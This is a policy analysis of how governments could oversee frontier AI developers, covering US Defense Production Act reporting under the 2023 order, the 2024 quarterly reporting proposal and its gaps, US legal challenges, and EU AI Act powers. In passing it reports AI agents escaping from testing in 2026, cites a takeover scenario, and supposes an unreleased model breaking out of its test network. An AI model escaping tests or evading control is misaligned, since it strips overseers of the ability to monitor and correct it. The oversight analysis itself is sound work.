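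It isn't always clear where a piece of information belongs. A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. The larger group would also receive some very dangerous information, such as test results showing that a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. The independent experts would need strong information security, but each extra recipient would still add to the risk of leaks.

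Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This discourages free-riding, but a careless developer that stayed out would miss warnings that might have made it more careful. To keep companies in, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each pay a deposit and get it back in stages as it takes part in good faith. They would also let companies withhold their names from rivals, but not from trusted government bodies.

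If reporting became compulsory, they would add a legal "safe harbour" to protect companies from liability arising from their reports. Without it, some developers might avoid rigorous tests because they would have to report the results.

### Watching models after release

Once a model is on sale, much of the information about it belongs to other companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app. Because the app runs on GPT-4, both Duolingo and the company hosting the model receive data about how people use the app.

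Stein and colleagues want governments to connect information about where companies have adopted a model, what people do with it, and what harm results. A single figure can be misleading. For example, if a developer refused half as many dangerous requests this quarter as last, misuse might have fallen or the filter might have got worse. Incident reports would help officials work out which.

Governments could begin by asking AI companies for usage by industry and region, minutes of downtime each month, the number of accounts closed for misuse, and anonymised chats from users who agreed to share them. Each kind of data has problems. For example, a company that must report misuse has a reason not to look hard for it, and people may behave differently when they know they are sharing their chats. The Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets Britain's statistics office require businesses to answer surveys,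 could serve as a model.

This kind of monitoring is much less effective for models with published weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately and officials may have no company to ask for information.

### How well the comparisons with other industries hold up

Wasil and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors as a model but don't examine how closely the two cases match. A nuclear plant's licence limits how it may run. An inspector can check the plant's operation against those limits, and the regulator can order it to shut down. An inspector at an AI developer would have no comparable licence to enforce and no agreed way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

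AI development is also harder to observe than a reactor, which stays in one place. A developer can run copies of a model in several data centres and change it at any time. An inspector would need access to the company's logs and internal messages more than a desk in its office. Still, someone who is there every day can notice things that reporting forms don't cover. The comparison therefore supports regular access, but it doesn't show what the inspector should look for, and access alone doesn't give the government power to act on what the inspector finds.

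The comparison with medicines works better for models that run on a company's own servers. The US Food and Drug Administration combines figures for whole populations with individual doctors' observations, and it can add a warning label or take a drug off the market. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in much the same way, but can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Experience in medicine also suggests that monitoring funded by industry can be poor without the right incentives.

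Transport safety boards have the best record. Stein and colleagues report that the boards' monitoring and investigations sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Investigators know when a plane has crashed, whereas an AI model may misbehave inside a company without leaving any sign that outsiders can see.

### Which assumptions survived

President Trump's revocation of the reporting order in January 2025 was the biggest disappointment for the planners of 2024. Wasil and colleagues had called the order's requirements "a useful first step" and suggested ways to strengthen them, but the interviews and inspectors they proposed could no longer build on it.

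Stein and colleagues wrote that risks "ultimately arise from real-world usage." This looks too narrow after AI agents escaped from testing in 2026. Wasil and colleagues assumed that agents might act outside their developers' control, and the escapes support that assumption, although escaping from a test is far less serious than the takeover in their scenario.

Voluntary access has gone somewhat better. Stein and colleagues hoped that governments would extend their testing agreements to cover models after release, and the US testing centre has agreements with three developers that do this. However, the centre no longer publishes its research, so it seems unlikely to produce the public rankings that Whittlestone and Clark wanted.

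The first scenario also assumed that US security officials would give loss of control lower priority than China or the misuse of AI. The US government now gives frontier AI much more attention, but a model that made AI research ten times faster would not count as a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 unless it also passed the cyber threshold.

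## Reporting by AI developers under the Defense Production Act, October 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order covered work by federal agencies, such as writing guidelines and hiring specialists, but Section 4.2 also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require reports from the companies behind the most powerful models. The planners of 2024 hoped to add interviews and inspectors to these reports, so it matters how much the government could have learned from the reports alone.

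### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

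A company can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so it would struggle to apply this definition in advance. The order got around the problem with numbers that a company can work out beforehand. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model that learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA, in more than 10²³ operations;
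- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second.

The order does not explain these thresholds. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen despite being far smaller than a chatbot. Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence before changing the conditions.

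Developers had to report on three subjects:

- **Training:** current and planned work on such models, and the physical and computer security around it.
- **Weights:** who owns and holds them, and how the company protects them.
- **Tests:** the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did in response.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim provision did not require them to run such tests, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that risk.

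Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. Officials could have used this information to check developers' reports. A cluster at the reporting threshold could complete about three training runs of reportable size in 90 days. If nobody reported a run on it, officials could have asked how the cluster was being used, although running existing models for customers would have been a valid explanation.

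Section 4.2 used the emergency sanctions law (IEEPA) instead of the DPA for foreign developers. It directed Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report any foreign customer that trained a large model on their machines, including customers who came through a foreign reseller. IEEPA requires a declared emergency, and Biden relied on one declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks.

### The first demands, January 2024

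The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. On 26 January Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that her department was using the DPA to conduct a survey. Bullock and colleagues quote her as saying that companies would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model". This was an exaggeration, since the order's threshold excluded nearly every model in training at the time.

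Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that the government was compelling both developers and owners of large clusters to report. Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two developers could therefore test for the same danger in different ways, which would have made their results hard for officials to compare.

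The government published very little else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), which tracked the order's 150 requirements, praised the administration for being much more open than its predecessors about earlier AI orders. But it found that Commerce had revealed no details of its dealings with developers or what they had supplied. Relying on public statements and press reports, it rated the DPA reporting "in progress". As of July 2024, Commerce had not published a notice or proposed rule about the reporting, according to Bullock and colleagues.

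In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau disclosed in the proposal that it had issued the survey on 26 January to companies identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models, and that answering was mandatory. It did not name the companies or print the questions.

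The confidentiality rule in section 705 of the DPA explains why the public has not seen the developers' answers. It is a weaker reason for withholding the blank questionnaire, since publishing that would have let outsiders judge whether the government's questions were sensible.

### The quarterly system proposed in September 2024

The bureau published its proposal on 11 September and gave the public a month to comment. The system would have worked as follows:

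1. A company would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The same went for acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches.
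2. The company would send the notice by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October, listing what it planned for the next six months.
3. The bureau would reply with questions. These had to cover training, weights and tests, as in the order, and could cover anything else about safety, reliability or national security.
4. The company would have 30 days to answer. If its answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to complete them, and the bureau could send them back as often as necessary. It would have seven days to answer follow-up questions, or longer if the bureau agreed.
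5. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop until it had something to report.

The trigger was simpler than the order's definition because it covered any sufficiently large training run. A company could not avoid sending a notice by arguing that its model was harmless. The bureau also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, so companies would have found it harder to escape the rule by spreading chips across neighbouring buildings. But it raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It left biological models to a separate survey.

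The bureau justified the proposal by saying that the defence industry was building AI into aircraft, tanks and security software, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The government also wanted to prepare for adversaries using such models. These reasons fit section 705, which provides for industry studies.

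The September proposal set no standards for safety or reliability and gave officials no power to delay a release. A company could report an alarming test result, put the model on sale the next day and still comply with the rule. Officials described broader aims in public. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, had told Boak in January that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, when it announced the proposal, called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

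The new survey would not have been much of a burden. The bureau expected it to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies that had to answer, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strange range from an agency that had been surveying these companies since January. The bureau may have been keeping the companies' answers confidential, or it may still not have known which companies exceeded them.

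Some commenters wanted the rule to go further. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware, and a confidential channel through which developers' employees could contact the government. The channel was much like the hotline that Wasil and colleagues had proposed that year.

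### When the government would have heard about a training run

Suppose a company plans a model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and trains it on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads. Engineers usually estimate the size of a training run by allowing six operations for each parameter and each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go on processing the token, and about four more go on working out how to adjust the parameter. The total is:

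6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This is 20% over the threshold, but only because the proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If it had counted the pair as one, the run would have come to 6 × 10²⁵ operations and the company would not have had to report it.

Suppose the company's cluster has 100,000 chips and a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, it would finish the run in 3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 35 days.

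If training had begun on 1 May, it would have ended on about 5 June. The table shows what the government would have received if the rule had been in force and the bureau had sent its questions on the day each notice arrived.

| Date | If the company had planned the run by January | If the company decided on the run on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | First notice, 106 days before training starts | Nothing about this run |
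| 14 February | Answers due on plans and security | Nothing about this run |
| 15 April | Second notice | Nothing about this run |
| 1 May | Training starts | Training starts |
| 15 May | Second set of answers due | Nothing about this run |
| 5 June | Training ends | Training ends |
| 15 July | Next notice date | First notice, 40 days after training ends |
| 14 August | Answers due if the bureau sent new questions | First answers due, 70 days after training ends |

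In the second case, one incomplete set of answers and one round of follow-up questions would have pushed the date to 4 September, three months after training ended. By then the company might have been selling the model for weeks.

The first case is more likely for a run this large, because few companies could obtain 100,000 chips at 11 days' notice. But a developer that already owned the cluster could switch it from one project to another fairly quickly. The proposed rule also did not define a "plan", so a company might have treated a run as only a possibility until shortly before it began. Larger clusters would make the problem worse, because with ten times as many chips, at the same efficiency, the company could complete the run in three and a half days.

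Even a company that gave early notice would have had no final test results to send in February or May, because the model was not finished. It would have been natural to ask for them after the July notice. But the draft rule provided for questions only after a company reported a large run or cluster. A developer that planned neither for the next six months could apparently have sent a one-line confirmation in July and never answered questions about the finished model.

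The bureau probably didn't intend this gap, since it wrote in its introduction to the proposal that reports would also cover the past quarter and any changes to earlier answers. It could have made this explicit in a final rule or demanded the results under section 705. The gap might rarely have mattered for a frontier developer, because such a company is nearly always planning another large training run or cluster.

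### What the reports would have missed

One advantage of the system over monitoring products on the market was that a large training run triggered a report even if the company never released the model. Officials would therefore have known that the model existed and which company to ask about it. Kwon and Casper complain that regulators in 2026 often know neither.

Internal deployment did not trigger a reporting requirement. A developer could finish a model in June and start using it on the company's own research code the same week without notifying anyone. The bureau's broad final category of questions would have let it ask about internal use, but only if it thought to, and the company could change how it used the model several times before the next round of questions.

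The proposed rule would also have missed some of what a model gains after its main training run. The order counted all the computing power used to train a model, whereas the rule counted the power used in a training run. It defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, so a company could treat each stage of training as a separate run. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the main stage and 4 × 10²⁵ for later stages might argue that it had nothing to report, although the total was 1.2 × 10²⁶, as in the example above.

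A developer can improve a finished model without further training by giving it new software tools, letting it work longer on each problem, or having many copies work together. The model may become much more capable while the total computation used to train it stays the same.

The threshold would have become less informative with time. By the estimates of falling computing needs that Barnett cites, a developer could match the model in the example after one year with between 2 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. The bureau promised to update its thresholds, but it suggested that updates might limit the number of additional companies that had to report, which implies raising them. Raising the threshold would keep attention on the very largest runs, but the bureau would lose sight of dangerous capabilities as they came to require less computing.

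The proposal had no separate duty to report incidents either. If someone had stolen a model's weights on 16 April, the day after a notice date, the company's July email would have needed to list only its plans. The company might have disclosed the theft in its answers due on 14 August, 120 days after it happened, but only if the bureau's questions covered it. New York's later law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Officials could have used section 705 immediately, but only if they had heard about the theft some other way.

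### The revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through the order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Comments on the proposed rule had closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA (2024), an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as a proposal that was neither enacted nor finalised. The quarterly notices therefore never began, and the January 2024 survey is the only collection of reports under section 4.2 that the government has publicly described.

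When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Commerce was no longer instructed to collect the reports, but it kept the power to do so. The proposed rule had cited that order as authority, along with the DPA and Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which delegates the section 705 power to Commerce. The revocation left the DPA and the 2012 order unchanged. The bureau had planned to run the new survey under its existing paperwork clearance for studies of defence industries, so it already had an administrative route for sending developers another questionnaire. Critics disputed whether section 705 covered these reports, but nobody had challenged this use of it in court by July 2024.

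The answers companies had already given remained confidential because the statute protects them. Voluntary testing did not depend on section 4.2 either. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI and then CAISSI, worked through agreements with developers and had a role under the national security memorandum of October 2024. Revoking the order did end its instruction to make cloud companies report foreign training runs.

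For a few months, another Commerce rule looked as though it might give the government some of the same information. On 13 January 2025, a week before the revocation, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some AI models under export control for the first time. The revocation left it in place because it was an export rule. Developers would have had to apply for a licence and describe the export before sending controlled weights abroad, but they could have kept the same weights at home without telling anyone. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the head of the bureau, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying.

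## The legal arguments over compelled reporting in the United States

President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order before anyone had challenged it in court, so no judge has ruled on whether section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets officials demand regular reports from AI developers. A developer resisting a new demand could argue that Congress never authorised it, and could also invoke the Constitution's protections for speech, for private papers and premises, and for property.

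### Did Congress authorise it?

Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress passed the DPA to increase production, but that President Biden was using it to restrict an industry. Utah and 19 other states questioned the order's legality in comments to NIST in February 2024 (cited by Bullock and colleagues). When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports later that year, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, accused it of abusing a Korean War law and threatening developers' proprietary information.

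Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is part of manufacturing any sophisticated product, so a law about production can cover it. They also doubt that a court would find a dangerous technology's security flaws irrelevant to an Act meant to protect the country. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, adds that presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes far from arms production. Officials used it to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to block Chinese takeovers of American chip companies.

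This reply works best for questions about whether a model is reliable and secure enough for the armed forces or a power company to use. Officials would need to justify more fully a question about how much of its research a developer had automated.

The critics are right that an open-ended duty departs from the bureau's one-off surveys. Bullock answers that nothing in the Act forbids a continuous survey, and he sees an advantage in letting the bureau change its questions as AI changes. But section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before beginning it, and a court might decide that a survey with no fixed questions and no end date had no defined scope or purpose. A set list of questions that the bureau reviewed every year would be easier to defend.

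Two changes in Supreme Court doctrine would help a challenger. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court named in 2022, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In a scenario published by NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, defence contractors delay a military mobilisation by challenging DPA orders under the major questions doctrine. The legal site Lawfare raises the same doctrine in discussing whether the government could use the DPA to make Anthropic retrain its model Claude.

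Both of those examples involve orders to make something, which are much more drastic than a demand for information. The bureau estimated that the quarterly survey would have cost the industry little. Section 705 also lets the President decide what information is necessary, and Congress can still grant this kind of discretion after the 2024 ruling. James Baker, a former federal judge whom Bullock quotes, called section 705 "clearly written" and its authority "strong", although he expected its use on AI companies to be controversial.

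The statutory objection to a survey therefore looks weak. It would be much stronger if officials blocked a company from releasing a model until they were satisfied with the company's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, so the Court may not approve if a president uses an old statute in a new and costly way.

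A legal challenge would also need a plaintiff, and Bullock thinks that probably only a developer subject to the reporting duty could bring one. The developers that commented on the 2024 proposal did not object to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted standard questions and limits on how the bureau used the information. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy backed the rule but saw a legal risk and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly, which would settle the statutory question.

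### When a report counts as speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use for laws requiring disclosure:

- Under strict scrutiny, the default, the government must show that it has narrowly tailored the law to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test.
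- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Most laws survive this test.

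These standards grew out of cases about statements to the public. A developer answering a section 705 questionnaire would be speaking only to officials, and courts disagree about how much that matters. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against an investment manager that did not want to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission which shares it held. The court treated a filing that only the commission would read as one of the many routine disclosures a government needs to function.

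The Supreme Court took a stricter view of mandatory confidential reports in 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, and said it would keep them private. The Court struck down the rule because it could discourage people from supporting a cause. This reasoning doesn't easily apply to a model's test scores, which don't identify donors.

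But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cited the donor case when it blocked a California law on children's safety online. The law required companies to write reports on the risks their services posed to children and give them to the state on request. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the reports would stay confidential, because the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the Ninth Circuit's view matters more to them than the Washington court's.

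The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to uphold laws that require companies to report facts. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the drug industry challenged an Oregon law that makes manufacturers report prices, costs and profits to a state agency after large price increases. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they concerned drugs on the market, and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. One judge dissented in part because the law also required companies to explain their pricing decisions.

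The court made a similar distinction in a ruling on California's climate reporting laws on 9 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). It allowed the state to require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not make them report the emissions of suppliers and customers, or predict how climate change might affect their business.

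By this reasoning, a developer's existing test scores are like emissions figures, while an estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe is like a climate forecast. California's and New York's AI laws require summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, perhaps because legislators thought summaries less intrusive, but requiring summaries may be harder to defend in the Ninth Circuit than requiring the data would have been.

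Other courts may be more lenient. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld a state law that makes social media companies report to the attorney general on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. The judge applied the *Zauderer* test, according to Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had blocked a nearly identical California law in 2024, and this conflict makes it more likely that the Supreme Court will eventually decide the question.

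The leading case on AI itself concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test and warned that xAI might still win later. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that a Ninth Circuit panel seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November.

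A victory for California would be of only limited help to a federal monitoring centre. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's main argument is that AB 2013 helps consumers choose between models. Consumers don't choose between models that developers use only in-house, and they would never see a confidential report. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' association, made a related argument to the Supreme Court about Oregon's law, saying that the required information describes neither the drug being sold nor the terms of a sale, and that its audience is not limited to potential parties to a sale.

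According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an executive order directs the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. A developer could quote the department's objections to those laws when challenging a similar federal demand.

### Subpoenas, inspections and live access

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but officials don't need a warrant or any sign of wrongdoing to demand a company's records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier court decree. The Court held that such an order is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.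 The producers had to write new reports, so the case supports questionnaires as well as requests for existing files.

A company must also be able to ask a neutral decision-maker, usually a judge, to review the demand before the company can be punished for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect a hotel's guest register on the spot and arrest an owner who refused. Section 705 probably meets this standard, because officials must ask a district court to enforce a subpoena. The section also makes wilful refusal a crime, but a 1964 Supreme Court decision on tax summonses suggests that a company can object in good faith without committing that crime.

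Continuous access is harder to justify. A judge can decide whether the documents on a list are relevant, but can't review next month's logs before they exist. The developer would have no chance to object before officials saw a particular record, and the logs might include customers' conversations. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and another rental site to hand over data on their local hosts every month. The city wanted to find illegal short-term rentals, but the judge did not think earlier cases allowed it to collect so much of the companies' customer data.

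A demand for information isn't unlawful just because it is repeated. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions to the Treasury. The banks knew in advance which facts they had to report. A weekly form with ten defined figures on training runs and test scores would be more like those bank reports, while giving the government a login to a developer's systems would be closer to the Airbnb law.

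Officials can sometimes inspect a business without a warrant if its industry has a long history of close regulation. In *Patel*, the Court listed only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. AI developers don't need a licence to operate, so their industry would be a poor candidate for the list. Officials using section 705 to inspect a developer's premises would therefore normally need the company's consent or a warrant, although a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime. The same would apply to the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

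A developer that consents under pressure may have less protection than one that receives a subpoena. The Cato Institute complained in October 2026 that the executive could penalise an uncooperative developer, for instance through export controls, without publishing its reasons. That would make the decision very hard to challenge in court. A developer that receives a subpoena has a written demand it can show a judge.

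### Trade secrets

The government must pay for private property that it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Court held that publishing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted without that guarantee, because it had chosen to submit the data in return for permission to sell its products.

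A developer answering a subpoena would have no such choice and would get nothing in return, so its claim would be stronger in that respect. But a secret keeps most of its commercial value if only officials see it. The main risk is publication, or a plan like that of Kolt and colleagues, under which rival developers would see each other's test results.

Oregon's drug law lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and Oregon had published none of them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's argument that any such publication would be a taking, after weighing the economic loss, the companies' reasonable expectations and the nature of the state's action. The judge who dissented on the speech claim agreed on this point, because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest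 exception. Section 705's confidentiality rule has a comparable exception for national defence.

A company that claims a trade secret also has to explain what the secret is. In the xAI case, the judge accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its datasets too abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI's position was also weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out.

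Once officials have a developer's answers, journalists and competitors can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Supreme Court widened this exemption in 2019 in a case about a newspaper's request for individual stores' food stamp revenue. The Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government with an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm, so a developer's unpublished test results should qualify easily.

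This exemption allows an agency to refuse a request but does not forbid it from releasing the information voluntarily. To prevent that release, a developer would have to rely on other laws, mainly section 705's confidentiality rule and the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. The exemption also does not let agencies withhold the information from Congress.

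### A demand for test results within 48 hours

Suppose an employee tells the Bureau of Industry and Security that an unreleased model at a San Francisco developer has broken out of its test network. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the bureau serves the company with a section 705 subpoena for all results from the model's cyber tests over the past 30 days, due by 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

The bureau could say that its inquiry was meant to protect critical infrastructure. The company would point out that the bureau's 2024 proposal allowed 30 days for first answers, and that Anthropic wanted more time than that. A judge would probably give this argument less weight if the results were already in one folder and the bureau could describe an urgent threat.

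A free-speech objection would probably fail because the company would be copying existing records rather than composing a statement. A trade-secret claim would not stop the demand either, because the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that a company in this position must hand over the information and seek compensation afterwards.

The company's best defence is delay. If it objected on Tuesday, the bureau would need a court order, and even an urgent hearing might not produce one by Wednesday morning. Officials can enter premises without a warrant to prevent imminent harm, but this exception fits an attack in progress better than a request for test scores. So in practice, the bureau would get the results within 48 hours only if the company chose to comply, perhaps for fear of the consequences of refusing.

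The bureau might also want more than a copy of existing results. The table lists the main objection to each version of the demand and a related question that no court has decided.

| What the bureau wants | Main objection | Undecided question |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test results | Congress did not authorise the demand | Does section 705 cover safety tests of AI models? |
| Results of a new test | Section 705 mentions records, reports and testimony, but not experiments | Can officials make a developer run a test? |
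| A written estimate of the danger | Compelled speech | Does the First Amendment protect a confidential opinion about an unreleased model? |
| Live access to all future results | Unreasonable search | Can officials demand a continuous feed from an AI developer? |
| Results to share with rival developers | Taking of trade secrets | Is sharing test results with a few competitors a taking if the public never sees them? |

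## Reporting laws in the European Union, US states, China and the United Kingdom, 2024 to 2026

When US officials question an AI developer under section 705, they are using a law written for defence suppliers. The European Union, California and New York have passed newer laws that apply specifically to frontier developers and list what those developers must report. China has added AI to its general emergency planning, while the United Kingdom still relies mainly on developers' consent.

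### What the European Commission can demand

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which broadly means models that are about as capable as the best in existence and whose failures could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order.

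The European Commission can start by requesting documents under *Article 91* of the AI Act. It may ask for the records that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check their compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The company "shall supply" the information. This power is narrower than section 705 in one respect, because requests must concern compliance with the AI Act rather than the state of an industry.

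If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, after the office consults a board of national representatives. The Commission can request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, "including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. European officials therefore have a clearer right to test a model than American officials have under section 705.

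The Commission still has to adopt detailed rules for these evaluations. It has consulted on a draft, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. It is also building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to take safety measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article does not expressly require an evaluation first. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

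The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million for ignoring a request, compared with $10,000 under section 705.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, built by the same company as the underlying model. Articles 91 to 93 don't give the office these powers over the model alone.

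### How outside experts can raise an alert

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must explain the facts and give a point of contact at the developer.

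A majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). On a full panel, that means 31 experts. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers.

The panel cannot directly demand a developer's files, but it can ask the Commission to request them. It can therefore more easily notice a danger in published research or a released model than one inside a company. Collecting 31 votes also seems too slow for responding to an escape in progress.

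### When developers must report an incident in the EU

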